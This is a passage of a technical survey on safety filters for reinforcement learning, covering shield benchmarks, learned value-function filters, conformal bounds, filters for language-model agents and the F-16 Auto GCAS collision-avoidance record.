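If the algorithm stores "accelerate" with the full reward, the agent learns that accelerating here is as good as holding, which is true as long as the shield is on. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action the shield chose, which correctly describes what happened in the environment.

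That advice does not suit every algorithm. On-policy algorithms assume that the recorded actions came from the policy they are improving, which is false when a shield substitutes its own action. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose, so a shield's substitutions are less of a problem for them. The difference was large in the benchmark described next.

### A benchmark with a pendulum and a quadrotor

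Krasowski and colleagues compared all three corrections on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent balances a pendulum upright. In the other, it holds a quadrotor, which can move only in a vertical plane, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They trained agents with four common algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN and PPO, and tested PPO with both continuous and discrete actions. They trained each configuration ten times, for 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All three corrections used the same precomputed safe set, so the comparison isolates the method of correction.

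No agent with a correction violated a constraint in either task. The next table gives results over 30 test episodes for quadrotor agents trained with an algorithm that stored the agent's own action and applied no penalty. Rewards closer to zero are better. The figures in brackets are the violation rate for the unfiltered agents and the share of steps corrected for the others.

| Algorithm | No filter | Random replacement | Backup replacement | Projection |
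|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 (0.94) | −0.39 (0.23) | −0.27 (0.27) | −0.31 (0.47) |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.11 (0.00) | −0.13 (0.02) | −0.34 (0.41) | −0.34 (0.46) |
| TD3 | −0.90 (0.95) | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.26 (0.05) | −0.25 (0.26) |
| SAC | −0.88 (0.96) | −0.15 (0.05) | −0.21 (0.17) | −0.20 (0.52) |

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement works best on average, and the table broadly supports this, though not for every algorithm. Projection beat random replacement for continuous PPO. Masking gave the best TD3 result (−0.16) but the worst filtered result for continuous PPO (−0.43). Many of these gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes, whose standard deviation reached 0.16. The difference in corrections was more consistent, with projection needing far more than random replacement for every algorithm.

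The researchers suggest this is because projection leaves the system close to the edge of what is safe, so the next step often has a smaller set of safe actions, and a few unsafe commands in a row can leave almost none. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so the researchers needed a fallback. They advise against projection unless a team already has a barrier function or a predictive filter.

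The tasks may favour random replacement. In both, the safe set surrounds the point where the agent should stay, so a random safe action is rarely bad. A random swerve would hurt performance more for a car that has to pass close to an obstacle. Krasowski and colleagues also cite Ceusters and colleagues' study of an energy system, in which replacement by a backup controller outperformed random replacement.

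On average across all the algorithms, penalising corrections gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections. The gain came largely from PPO. With continuous PPO and random replacement, the penalty improved the reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut the share of corrected steps from 0.23 to 0.10. The penalty made no difference to SAC with random replacement and made TD3 slightly worse.

Crediting the executed action harmed both versions of PPO, an on-policy algorithm. With random replacement, the share of corrected steps rose to 86% for the version with continuous inputs and 82% for the version that chooses from a list of actions. Crediting the executed action did not harm the off-policy algorithms TD3 and SAC, which needed corrections in 7% and 5% of steps. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible and crediting the executed action only with off-policy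 algorithms.

### When a filter costs no performance

Even if an agent learns well under a filter, the filter might still stop it from ever reaching the best safe behaviour. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this does not happen if the filter is permissive enough. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The filter is the ideal one of Hsu and colleagues, which changes only actions that would take the system out of the largest safe set.
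- Training starts inside that set.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm would converge on an ordinary Markov decision process of this kind.

Under these conditions, the agent stays safe throughout training, and the algorithm converges with the filter in place. The resulting policy, combined with the filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never violates a constraint.

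The main step of the proof compares two equations for the highest achievable reward. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter returns in state s for the agent's action a, let r be the reward, and let β be a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent under the filter can achieve at most

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + β·E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state after φ(s, a) and E is the average over the possible next states. An agent that has no filter but restricts itself to safe actions can achieve at most

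V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + β·E[V(s′)] }.

In the first equation, a ranges over all actions, but φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, because the filter always returns a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged. Both equations therefore maximize over the same set of actions, which makes them the same equation. Because β is below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both cases.

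For example, at d = 3 and v = 2, the grid car's agent can command three actions, but the shield lets only holding and braking reach the car. An agent that behaves safely without a shield chooses between the same two actions. The shielded agent's third command is redundant and doesn't lower the best result it can achieve.

Oh and colleagues then show that the learned policy gets the same reward in the filtered environment as the policy and filter get together in the real one. If training stops when the policy's reward is within a small margin of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within the same margin of the best reward that can be achieved safely.

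The theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, which may collect less reward than an unsafe one. It does not address how long learning takes. It assumes a fixed filter, so it does not cover one that relearns its model during training. It covers a filter that latches or follows a stored plan only if the state includes the filter's memory.

Real filters are rarely ideal. In the two equations, a stricter filter returns a smaller set of actions, and the agent can do no better than the best policy within that set. If the reward is for arriving early, an agent trained under the earlier filter, which relies on only half-strength braking, will be slower than necessary, however well it learns.

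Changing the filter can recover some of this loss. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, observe that a fixed barrier filter added to a finished controller is often too conservative. They instead train the controller together with the function α, which limits how fast the machine may use up its safety margin. α can vary from state to state as long as it is zero at the edge of the safe set. In a simple simulated system, the resulting controller followed the desired commands more closely than a barrier filter with a fixed α did, and it satisfied all the constraints. The network imitates given commands instead of learning from rewards, so the experiment addresses the performance lost to a badly tuned filter but does not test how an agent would learn under the new one.

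### Tests of the theorem

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. A small wheeled robot either drove to a goal between four pillars or circled as fast as it could along a marked line. In both tasks a square wall surrounded the area, and touching the wall or a pillar counted as a violation.

The robot's sensors supply 72 numbers in the goal task and 40 in the circle task, far too many to compute a safe set on a grid, so the researchers used filters with learned components. One filter assessed each command using a learned estimate of its safety. The other, like model predictive shielding, simulated a backup run before passing each command. It used a learned backup policy and a horizon of 100 steps, with a standstill as the safe end state. The researchers compared agents under these filters with an unfiltered SAC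 agent, whose episode ended at the first violation, and an agent that used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected amount of violation without ruling it out.

The agents under the simulating filter committed no violations in five training runs per task. Those under the filter that relied on the learned estimate committed some, but fewer than the agents trained with either unfiltered method. In the goal task, both filtered agents reached about the same reward as the unfiltered SAC agent, and CPO matched them only after much longer training. In the circle task, the agent under the simulating filter learned faster and earned clearly more reward than all the others.

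The results may differ between the tasks because high speed near the wall earns a high reward in the circle task, so an unfiltered agent keeps crashing while it learns. In the goal task, the shortest path often misses every obstacle, so the filter has fewer crashes to prevent.

Filtered training took more steps than these comparisons suggest. The agents trained for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task, but the backup policy had already trained for two million steps, and the violation count covers only the later stage. The extra training makes sense if one filter serves many agents, which is possible as long as the robot, environment and constraints stay the same.

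Five runs of 100,000 steps without a violation are also limited evidence of safety. By the rule from the first section, they show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about six per million steps, but only if the rate is constant, which is doubtful while the agent is still learning. The case for the simulating filter's safety rests more on its design, because the filter checks each plan before relying on it. Five runs per method can reveal a large and consistent difference in reward. If two methods were equally good, all five runs of the first would beat all five of the second only once in 252 comparisons. Small differences between five-run averages are weak evidence that one method is better.

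The theorem requires a filter to protect the largest safe set exactly, but these filters only approximated that set. The results are consistent with the theorem and suggest that a good approximation can be enough, at least for a slow robot that can stop.

### When many commands become one

The theorem assumes that the algorithm converges to the best policy. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that filters can make convergence harder for algorithms that improve a policy in small steps.

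TD3, for example, trains an actor, which turns each state into a command, and two critics, which estimate the total reward that will follow. It uses two critics to guard against overestimates. Training shifts the actor's commands in the direction that raises a critic's estimate. Projection interferes with this, even with a single critic, because it maps many unsafe commands to the same safe input, an effect that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing.

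At x1 = −1 and speed 1, the barrier filter with α(h) = h allows the car an input of at most −0.5. It changes commands of −0.4, 0 and +1 to −0.5, so all three lead to the same next state and reward. Suppose the best input for the task is −0.8 and the actor currently commands 0. A slightly lower command produces the same result, so the actor can't learn from commands near 0 that it should brake harder.

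How this affects training depends on where the designer puts the filter. In the simpler arrangement, also used in the theorem of Oh and colleagues, the filter is part of the environment. The critic then evaluates the actor's raw commands. A perfect critic would give every command above −0.5 the same value, so the actor would have no gradient to follow there.

The alternative is to make the filter the last layer of the actor. The critic now evaluates only safe inputs and can learn that −0.8 is better than −0.5. To pass this information back to the actor, the algorithm multiplies three slopes:

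(critic's estimate per change in input) × (input per change in command) × (command per change in the actor's weights)

Above −0.5, changing the command does not change the input, so the middle slope is zero and so is the product. With several inputs, only the part of the slope that points straight out of the safe region disappears. The actor can still move along the edge, but at a corner the slope may disappear in every direction.

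In theory, the two arrangements lose the same information. But a learned critic always has some error, which usually leaves some slope in the region that should be flat, while the zero in the filter's own slope is exact. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected the problem to be worse with the filter inside the policy.

They also prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both arrangements. Some algorithms, such as A2C, sample commands from a learned distribution and use a critic that evaluates only states. For these algorithms, every training update is also the same, so the choice of arrangement doesn't affect what the agent learns.

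### Remedies for lost information

One remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the command and the safe input. In the car example, a command of 0 then gets a higher reward than +1, and −0.4 gets a higher reward than 0, so the critic's estimate again rises towards the permitted range.

If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot fix the zero slope. Designers can instead add the squared distance directly to the actor's training loss. This pulls the command to the edge of the permitted range, −0.5 in the example, but no further, because the distance is zero inside the range. Markgraf and colleagues propose adding a network called the penalty critic, which learns to predict all future penalties. It can guide the actor further inside the range, because a command of −0.5 now may lead to more corrections later than a command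 of −0.8.

They tested these remedies on four simulated tasks: a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point robot steering around three obstacles, and a building whose battery and heat pump had to keep the rooms comfortable at low cost. Each version had seven training runs. The table shows the average return with TD3, where return is the total reward in a test episode and values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the best result among four penalty strengths.

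| Task | Filter in the environment | With penalty | Filter in the policy | With distance term | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

As the analysis predicts, the filter inside the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks when no remedy was used, partly because some training runs never converged. Both remedies improved the result on every task. The penalty critic did better where good performance and safety mostly go together, while the distance term did better in the navigation task, where the shortest path runs along the edge of the permitted region and the agent gains nothing by moving further inside.

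The comparison somewhat favours the remedies, because each had four attempts and the plain versions had one. Returns also varied widely between runs and starting points, with standard deviations of more than 10 in most of the quadrotor and navigation results. Markgraf and colleagues report from statistical tests that at least one of the remedies inside the policy always did at least as well as the penalised filter in the environment. But training took about 4 to 12 times as long with the filter inside the policy.

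These results qualify the earlier advice to penalise corrections. With TD3 and the filter in the environment, the penalty helped on the quadrotor, made little difference in navigation, and reduced the return on the pendulum and the building even at its best setting. On the pendulum, the strongest penalty lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. A penalty changes the agent's objective, and a large one can make avoiding corrections more important than the task. The two studies share three researchers and use similar pendulum and quadrotor tasks, so the second extends the first rather than independently replicating it. For an engineer who wants to start simply, Markgraf and colleagues consider the unpenalised filter in the environment a strong baseline.

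### Is the trained policy safe without its filter?

A policy can be optimal under a filter and still crash at once without it. When the car is at x1 = −2 with speed 2, on the edge of the safe set, the least restrictive filter turns every command into full braking. A policy that commands full acceleration in this state therefore earns the same reward as one that commands full braking, and both are optimal under the theorem of Oh and colleagues. Without the filter, the first policy would hit the wall, so Oh and colleagues' recipe keeps the same filter in place after training, as Alshiekh and colleagues also advised for shields.

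Training under a filter may also leave an agent with no experience of what happens outside the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues note that unfiltered agents can sometimes know more about how the system behaves, because they have tried unsafe actions.

The experiments measured trained policies with the filter still on, so the closest available measure of how much a policy depends on the filter is how often the filter corrects it. An episode with no corrections would have gone exactly the same way without the filter, given the same start and disturbances. Many corrections are less conclusive, because most filters also block harmless commands and the episode might have ended safely without one.

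By this measure, dependence ranged from almost none to nearly total. Krasowski and colleagues trained a quadrotor agent with PPO on a list of actions, with random replacement and a penalty. It needed so few corrections in 30 episodes that the share rounds to zero, though even 30 episodes without a correction would show only that fewer than about one in ten episodes needs any. Their SAC agents under projection needed a correction in about half of all steps. On the quadrotor of Markgraf and colleagues, the unpenalised TD3 agent with the filter in the environment triggered about 194 corrections per episode, apparently in almost every step.

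Penalties can reduce this dependence, though not reliably. With the strongest penalty, corrections on the quadrotor fell from 194 to 46 per episode and the return improved. In the building, corrections fell from 17 to none, but the return dropped from −16.1 to −20.9. In the navigation task, the same penalty raised corrections from 84 to 97 per episode and lowered the return from −34.2 to −48.1. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the navigation result to the difficulty of weighing safety against performance when the best route runs close to the obstacles.

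An agent can also depend on the particular filter it trained with. Suppose the grid car's agent trained under a shield that replaces "accelerate" with "hold" at d = 3 and v = 2, and it learned to command "accelerate" there because the result is the same as commanding "hold". If engineers later install a shield that enforces the same requirement but substitutes "brake", the car is just as safe, but it slows down where the agent had learned to keep its speed. The agent may then need retraining.

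## Experiments on filters that are themselves learned

In the tests by Oh and colleagues, the robot's sensors supplied up to 72 numbers, so the researchers had to train parts of the filter as well as the policy. Many other machines also need filters that are partly learned. For a problem with nine variables, a grid with 101 points per variable would hold about 10^18 values. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) instead approximates the value function of a nine-variable problem with a neural network of under a million weights. Barrier functions are often hard to find too, and *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) surveys ways to learn them from data. Neural networks also serve as backup controllers, which engineers often train together with the value function.

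The proof for the exact value function V requires its recursion to hold at every state. A trained network satisfies the recursion only approximately, and mainly near the states in its training data. For the braking car, V is the gap left after an emergency stop. If a network overestimates V by 0.1 everywhere, the least restrictive filter passes commands until the true value is −0.1, and the car then hits the wall at a speed of about 0.45 despite full braking. If the network underestimates V by 0.1, the car stops 0.1 units short of the wall.

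Barrier filters also use the slope of the function, which can be wrong even when its values are nearly right. A ripple of height 0.01 that repeats every 0.063 units has slopes of up to 1, enough to cancel the true slope of V with respect to the car's position.

### A binary cost or a continuous margin

To train a value function, a reinforcement learning algorithm collects records that each contain a state, an input and the next state. For each record, it computes a target and moves the network's estimate towards it.

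With a binary cost, c is 1 if the machine violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and the target is

c + (1 − c)·β·(estimate for the next step),

where β is a discount slightly below 1. A crash gives a target of 1, the step before it moves towards β, and the step before that towards β². The estimate therefore measures the risk of a crash, with later crashes counting for less. But a car that stops just short of the wall produces the same zeros as a parked one. Hsu and colleagues note that this sparse signal makes learning slow, and that the algorithm learns only from failures.

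The alternative uses the margin m, such as the distance to the wall. The target becomes

(1 − β)·m + β·min{m, best estimate at the next state}.

The network now learns from every run, including near misses. For a car that brakes fully from speed 2, it learns a value near 0 if the car started 2 units from the wall and near 1 if it started 3 units away.

The discount is needed because the recursion alone does not correct every error. Suppose the estimate is −5 at every state. Without β, the target at a state with a margin of 2 is min{2, −5} = −5, so the network never changes. With β = 0.99, the target is 0.02 − 4.95 = −4.93, and repeated updates lead to a single solution. The discount also introduces a small bias towards optimism. If the margin is 2 now and will be −0.01 from the next step on, whatever the controller does, the discounted value is 0.02 − 0.0099, or about +0.01. Even a perfectly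 trained network would classify that state as safe, which is one reason to switch to the backup at a value somewhat above zero.

When the equations of motion are known, the network can be trained without recorded runs. Kim and colleagues penalise the network for violating the variational inequality at sampled states.

### Filtering from camera images

Some failures are easy to see and hard to write as a formula, such as sweets spilling from a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, filter a robot's commands from camera images in these steps:

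1. Train a world model, which compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an input changes it.
2. Label images as safe or failed, and train a classifier whose output serves as the margin m.
3. Train the value function and the backup controller on the world model's predictions, so that the real robot needs no further failures.

The first test used a simulated car with only three state variables, for which the correct answer can be computed on a grid. The image-based network classified 97.6 per cent of states correctly, against 98.0 per cent for a network that received the true state. From 250 starting states in which an exact controller stays safe, the image-based backup avoided the obstacle in 240 and the true-state backup in 246.

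In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The researchers compared two filters that shared a world model and classifier but used different training signals. They tested each filter from 50 starting positions.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Binary cost, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
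| Binary cost, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Margin | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With 50 runs each, the drop from 18 toppled blocks to 10 could partly be luck. The difference in unfinished tasks is much clearer. At almost the same violation rate, the stricter binary filter left 35 tasks unfinished, while the margin filter left none.

In a test on a real robot arm, the filter had to stop a badly trained policy from spilling an open bag of Skittles. The policy spilled some in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of only one Skittle each. A well-trained policy worked equally well with and without the filter.

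The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Gaps in the training data can also cause less serious errors. When the simulated car's world model was trained without any right turns, the filter was too cautious and wrongly treated states that required one as unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

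Each new constraint normally requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a single filter for many constraints, and the user sets the current constraint with an image of what the robot should avoid.

### Sampling along the edge of the safe set

A filter's decisions depend mostly on how accurate the network is near the edge of the safe set, but few uniformly sampled states lie there. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) deliberately generate states near that edge.

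For the braking car, the calculation would start at the wall with speed 0, the one state in which the car touches the limit without crossing it, and run full braking backwards in time. One time unit earlier, the car was at x1 = −0.5 with speed 1, and two units earlier, it was at x1 = −2 with speed 2. Both states have h = 0, so they lie on the edge. For more complicated machines, Pontryagin's principle, a classical condition for optimal control, gives the input to use at each moment.

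This sampling method was tested on a car model with eight state variables, with four networks trained for each setting. With small networks and little training, it lowered the failure rate from 0.66 under uniform sampling to 0.30. With larger networks and the same training, the rate fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. Longer training also narrowed the gap between the two sampling methods, with failure rates as low as about 0.08. The new samples also gave a safe set closer to the reference, but the reference was itself a larger network, since nobody can compute the exact set for this car.

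A learned filter then ran in a real car, with a person driving at the limits of handling around an oval track on a skid pad. The filter is a quadratic program built on a learned control barrier-value function and runs in about 3 milliseconds. It cut the requested torque by more than 1,200 newton metres before turns, slowing the car from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second, and changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians near the track's edges. The car stayed on the track throughout. In one turn the driver steered too little, and the car left the track in a simulation that used the driver's unfiltered inputs. The drive shows that a learned filter can anticipate a turn on real hardware. It did not include a filter trained on uniform samples, so the evidence for the sampling method comes from the simulations.

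### Checking each plan at run time

One way to regain a guarantee is to check each recovery plan before relying on it, as with any unverified backup. In a design by Hsu and colleagues, the backup controller trains against a second network that searches for the worst disturbance. At run time, the filter checks every state the machine could reach under disturbances within a stated bound.

The guarantee is then as strong as for a hand-written backup. It requires equations of motion, a valid disturbance bound and a terminal set, and the check takes computing time and causes some unnecessary interventions. A filter that works from images gains little, because the learned model is the only one available for the check.

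A designer can also keep learning out of the safety constraints altogether. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, consider a learned policy that proposes several manoeuvres at once, such as parking on the left or on the right. An ordinary predictive filter stays close to one proposal, and if a wall blocks it, the car may stop for good. Their filter instead chooses the plan that minimises

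−log Σ w_m·N(plan; μ_m, Σ_m),

subject to the usual limits on states and inputs. Here N is a bell-shaped density centred on manoeuvre μ_m with spread Σ_m, and w_m is the policy's preference for it. A plan close to any of the manoeuvres scores well, so the filter can move to another one without a separate switching rule. A bad proposal can make the car slow or leave it stuck, but it does not loosen the constraints.

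The experiment covered 100 simulated parking scenarios with four possible spaces. In half of them, a wall blocked the side that the policy preferred. With a two-second horizon, the new filter parked the car in all 50 blocked scenarios and 49 of the 50 open ones. A filter that followed only the preferred manoeuvre parked it in none of the blocked scenarios and all 50 open ones, and one that filtered each manoeuvre separately parked it in none of the blocked scenarios and 17 open ones. The new filter took about 80 milliseconds per step, which fits the 100-millisecond cycle, while separate filtering took 237 to 351 milliseconds.

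None of the filters caused a collision, though 100 scenarios can rule out only collision rates above about 3 per cent. Jun and Joa use no terminal set and do not guarantee that a plan will exist at the next step. This hardly matters in their simulation, where the car can stop in a single step, but it would matter for a car with ordinary brakes.

### Statistical bounds

A second approach measures the network's errors and corrects for them. Kim and colleagues simulated three cars that must avoid each other, from three million starting states. For each run, they compared the learned value at the start with the smallest margin that occurred. They chose a correction δ large enough to cover the errors at a confidence of 98.5 to 99.5 per cent and subtracted it from the network's output. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound future ones without assuming that they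 follow a particular distribution.

In tests with the quadratic program, a standard neural barrier function judged the start safe and then let the cars collide in 28 to 31 per cent of runs. The new network did so in 0.8 to 2.2 per cent of runs before the correction and in none after it. But in 7 to 16 per cent of runs, the corrected version rejected a start that was safe. This share rose with γ, the permitted rate of decrease, because faster approaches to the edge needed a larger correction.

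Real wheeled robots also ran for five minutes per setting. With γ = 0.5, the robots had 0.4 collisions a minute using the new network, 4.2 using the standard one and 7.4 without a filter. Some of the remaining collisions happened outside the region the network had trained on.

The bound assumes a known model, accurate state estimates and exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the cases met in use with the test cases would not change the statistics. A source of commands that steers the system towards the network's mistakes breaks exchangeability, and a 99 per cent guarantee over random starts can then fail on every run.

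Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, drop exchangeability and adjust the filter during operation. After each step, their method, adaptive conformal filtering, computes how far the network overestimated the value of the last input. It keeps a list of these overestimates and adds an allowance, q, to the value that the next command must reach. The allowance covers a share 1 − a of the list, and a changes after every step:

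a ← a + 0.05·(0.2 − e),

where e is 1 if the last overestimate exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. An error lowers a by 0.04 and so tends to raise the allowance, while a correct bound raises a by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is an error, which is the target rate of 0.2. If a starts at 0.2, the error rate after T steps differs from the target by at most 17/T, or 0.017 after 1,000 steps.

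Huriot and colleagues call this a "soft safety guarantee". It allows errors in up to a fifth of steps in the long run, and it applies to the learned value, not to real collisions. If an obstacle is missing from both the margin and the value function, their predictions agree, the method records no error, and the machine drives into the obstacle.

The tests used a simulated car and a car task from Safety Gymnasium, both with image observations. The table gives the average number of steps per run at which the learned value fell below its limit. Runs lasted about 600 steps for the simulated car and 1,000 for Safety Gymnasium.

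| Task | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Car, random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Car, random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Car, both random | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 287.2 | 140.1 | 19.9 to 54.1 |

The range in the last row covers target error rates from 0.1 to 0.5. The simulated car always reached its goals. In Safety Gymnasium, the agent reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 to 1.3 with the adaptive one. The researchers chose the fixed threshold for its balance of safety and progress, so a stricter fixed threshold might also have reduced the violations.

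### Verifying the network

Formal verification would prove that the network satisfies the barrier condition at every state in a region. Hsu and colleagues mention one method, for barrier functions learned from demonstrations, that relies on smoothness. Suppose the condition holds with a margin of 0.1 at each test point, and the margin changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. The condition then holds within 0.02 of each point, so points 0.04 apart cover a line. One state variable with a range of 2 units needs 50 points, but nine such variables need at least 50⁹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Other methods calculate bounds on the network and its derivatives over whole regions, and split a region when the bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds.

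If verification succeeds, the original invariance proof again applies in full, with no extra computation at run time. Engineers need equations for the machine and a network small enough to analyse, and they have to repeat the verification after any retraining. For a filter that works from images, they would also need a mathematical model of the images the camera can produce.

### Filters for language models

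Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models. How much of the proof survives depends mainly on where the filter sits.

| Position of the filter | State | Command | Constraint | Does the proof carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the language model and a machine | Position, speed and similar quantities | Motion that the model requests | Physical limits | Yes, under the usual conditions |
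| Around an agent that acts through text | Recent observations and actions | Text such as "steer left", or a click | A margin in the world, such as distance or money left | Only for an exact filter, not a trained one |
| Inside text generation | Numbers that represent the text within the model | A proposed change to those numbers | A limit on a score such as toxicity | Only for an idealised model |

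The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes the first arrangement, in which a barrier filter corrects a language model's commands before they reach the machine. The filter's proof covers these commands like any others.

In text generation, *BarrierSteer* (2026) treats a model's internal activations as the state and steers them with learned barrier constraints. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does prove a result. It treats the network's layers as time and adjusts the representation of the first token (a word or part of one). Here h is a toxicity threshold minus the last token's score. The adjustment affects this score only indirectly, so the filter applies the barrier rule twice, as with the car's distance to the wall.

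To keep h above a margin ε, the filter limits the growth of a penalty such as log(h/(h − ε)), which becomes infinite as h approaches ε. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 at h = 0.2 and 2.4 at h = 0.11. The proof assumes continuous layers and unlimited adjustments, and it leaves out the random choice of words. Singh and colleagues state that it does not establish anything about how a deployed model behaves. Even under the proof's assumptions, a low toxicity score is meaningful only to the extent that the classifier producing it is accurate.

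In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) filter the actions of agents. They argue that most guardrails for language models can only refuse, which doesn't help when a car is already heading for an obstacle. They trained a small language model (one billion parameters) on the margin signal described above to judge actions and propose safer ones.

In a simulated driving task described to the agent in text, this model failed in 18.8 per cent of runs when it drove by itself. A similar controller with access to the true state failed in 13.2 per cent. A version that learned from another language model's verdicts on single actions failed in 55.6 per cent. When used as a filter, the same model also raised the success rates of three driving agents. A classifier that could only stop the run did not raise them.

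The trained monitor does not meet the first condition of the general theorem, which is that the monitor must never accept a dangerous input. It detected only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own backup would fail.

In a shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart under a 50-dollar budget before checkout by removing at most five items. The trained model succeeded with seven of eight carts, up from five before training. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training, but eight carts are too few to rank the methods.

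In the last test, the filter could only advise a driver played by another language model. Its advice reduced the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent with one who listened only to urgent warnings. The prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so this test measured how well the filter could persuade the driver. The safety proof does not apply to a filter that only advises, because the driver can ignore it.

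## Records from aircraft in service

For years, F-16 fighters had a ground-collision system that could only warn the pilot. A pilot writing in Fighter Sweep recalls that its warnings usually came late or at very low altitude, and that some were false. The later Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed together, takes control and flies the recovery itself. Its service record since 2014 is the best evidence of how a safety filter performs outside a laboratory.

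### An unconscious pilot over Arizona

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity) and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, as Hobbs and colleagues recount. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him three times by radio to recover.

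At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

### A single recovery manoeuvre

Auto GCAS is a Simplex design that simulates its backup, a recovery manoeuvre. It uses navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. It takes control when that path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. Auto GCAS holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or start it manually.

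As with the car's brakes, a weaker recovery has to begin earlier. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021), on a crash in Michigan, estimates that an F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 550 knots needs about 2,000 feet of height to recover at 7 g and 3,500 to 4,000 feet at 4 g. Some dives that a pilot could still escape by pulling 7 g are therefore too low for a 5 g recovery.

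A fixed manoeuvre also rules out other escapes, such as a turn along a valley. But engineers can verify it in advance, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it from their training. Other aircraft may need a choice of manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system against mid-air collisions that considers nine manoeuvres, and experimental ground-collision systems for small drones and cargo aircraft that consider three or more. One popular rule for such systems is to intervene only when the last available manoeuvre is about to become impossible.

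Before Auto GCAS entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If each recovery had the same chance of failing, that chance was below about one in 560 under the test conditions, with 95 per cent confidence.

### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order: first do no harm, then do not interfere, and last prevent collisions. The first group prohibits a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, when its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is too high, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The second group prohibits a recovery during landing and lets the pilot turn the system off. The third group includes the instruction to pull up when the ground is too close.

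Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* describes early opposition, including from fighter pilots.

The order also makes sense because the system runs on every flight, while very few flights are about to hit the ground. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 US Air Force F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, fewer than three a year. If a fleet made 200,000 flights a year and the recovery system caused an accident on one flight in 50,000, it would cause four accidents a year, more than it could prevent.

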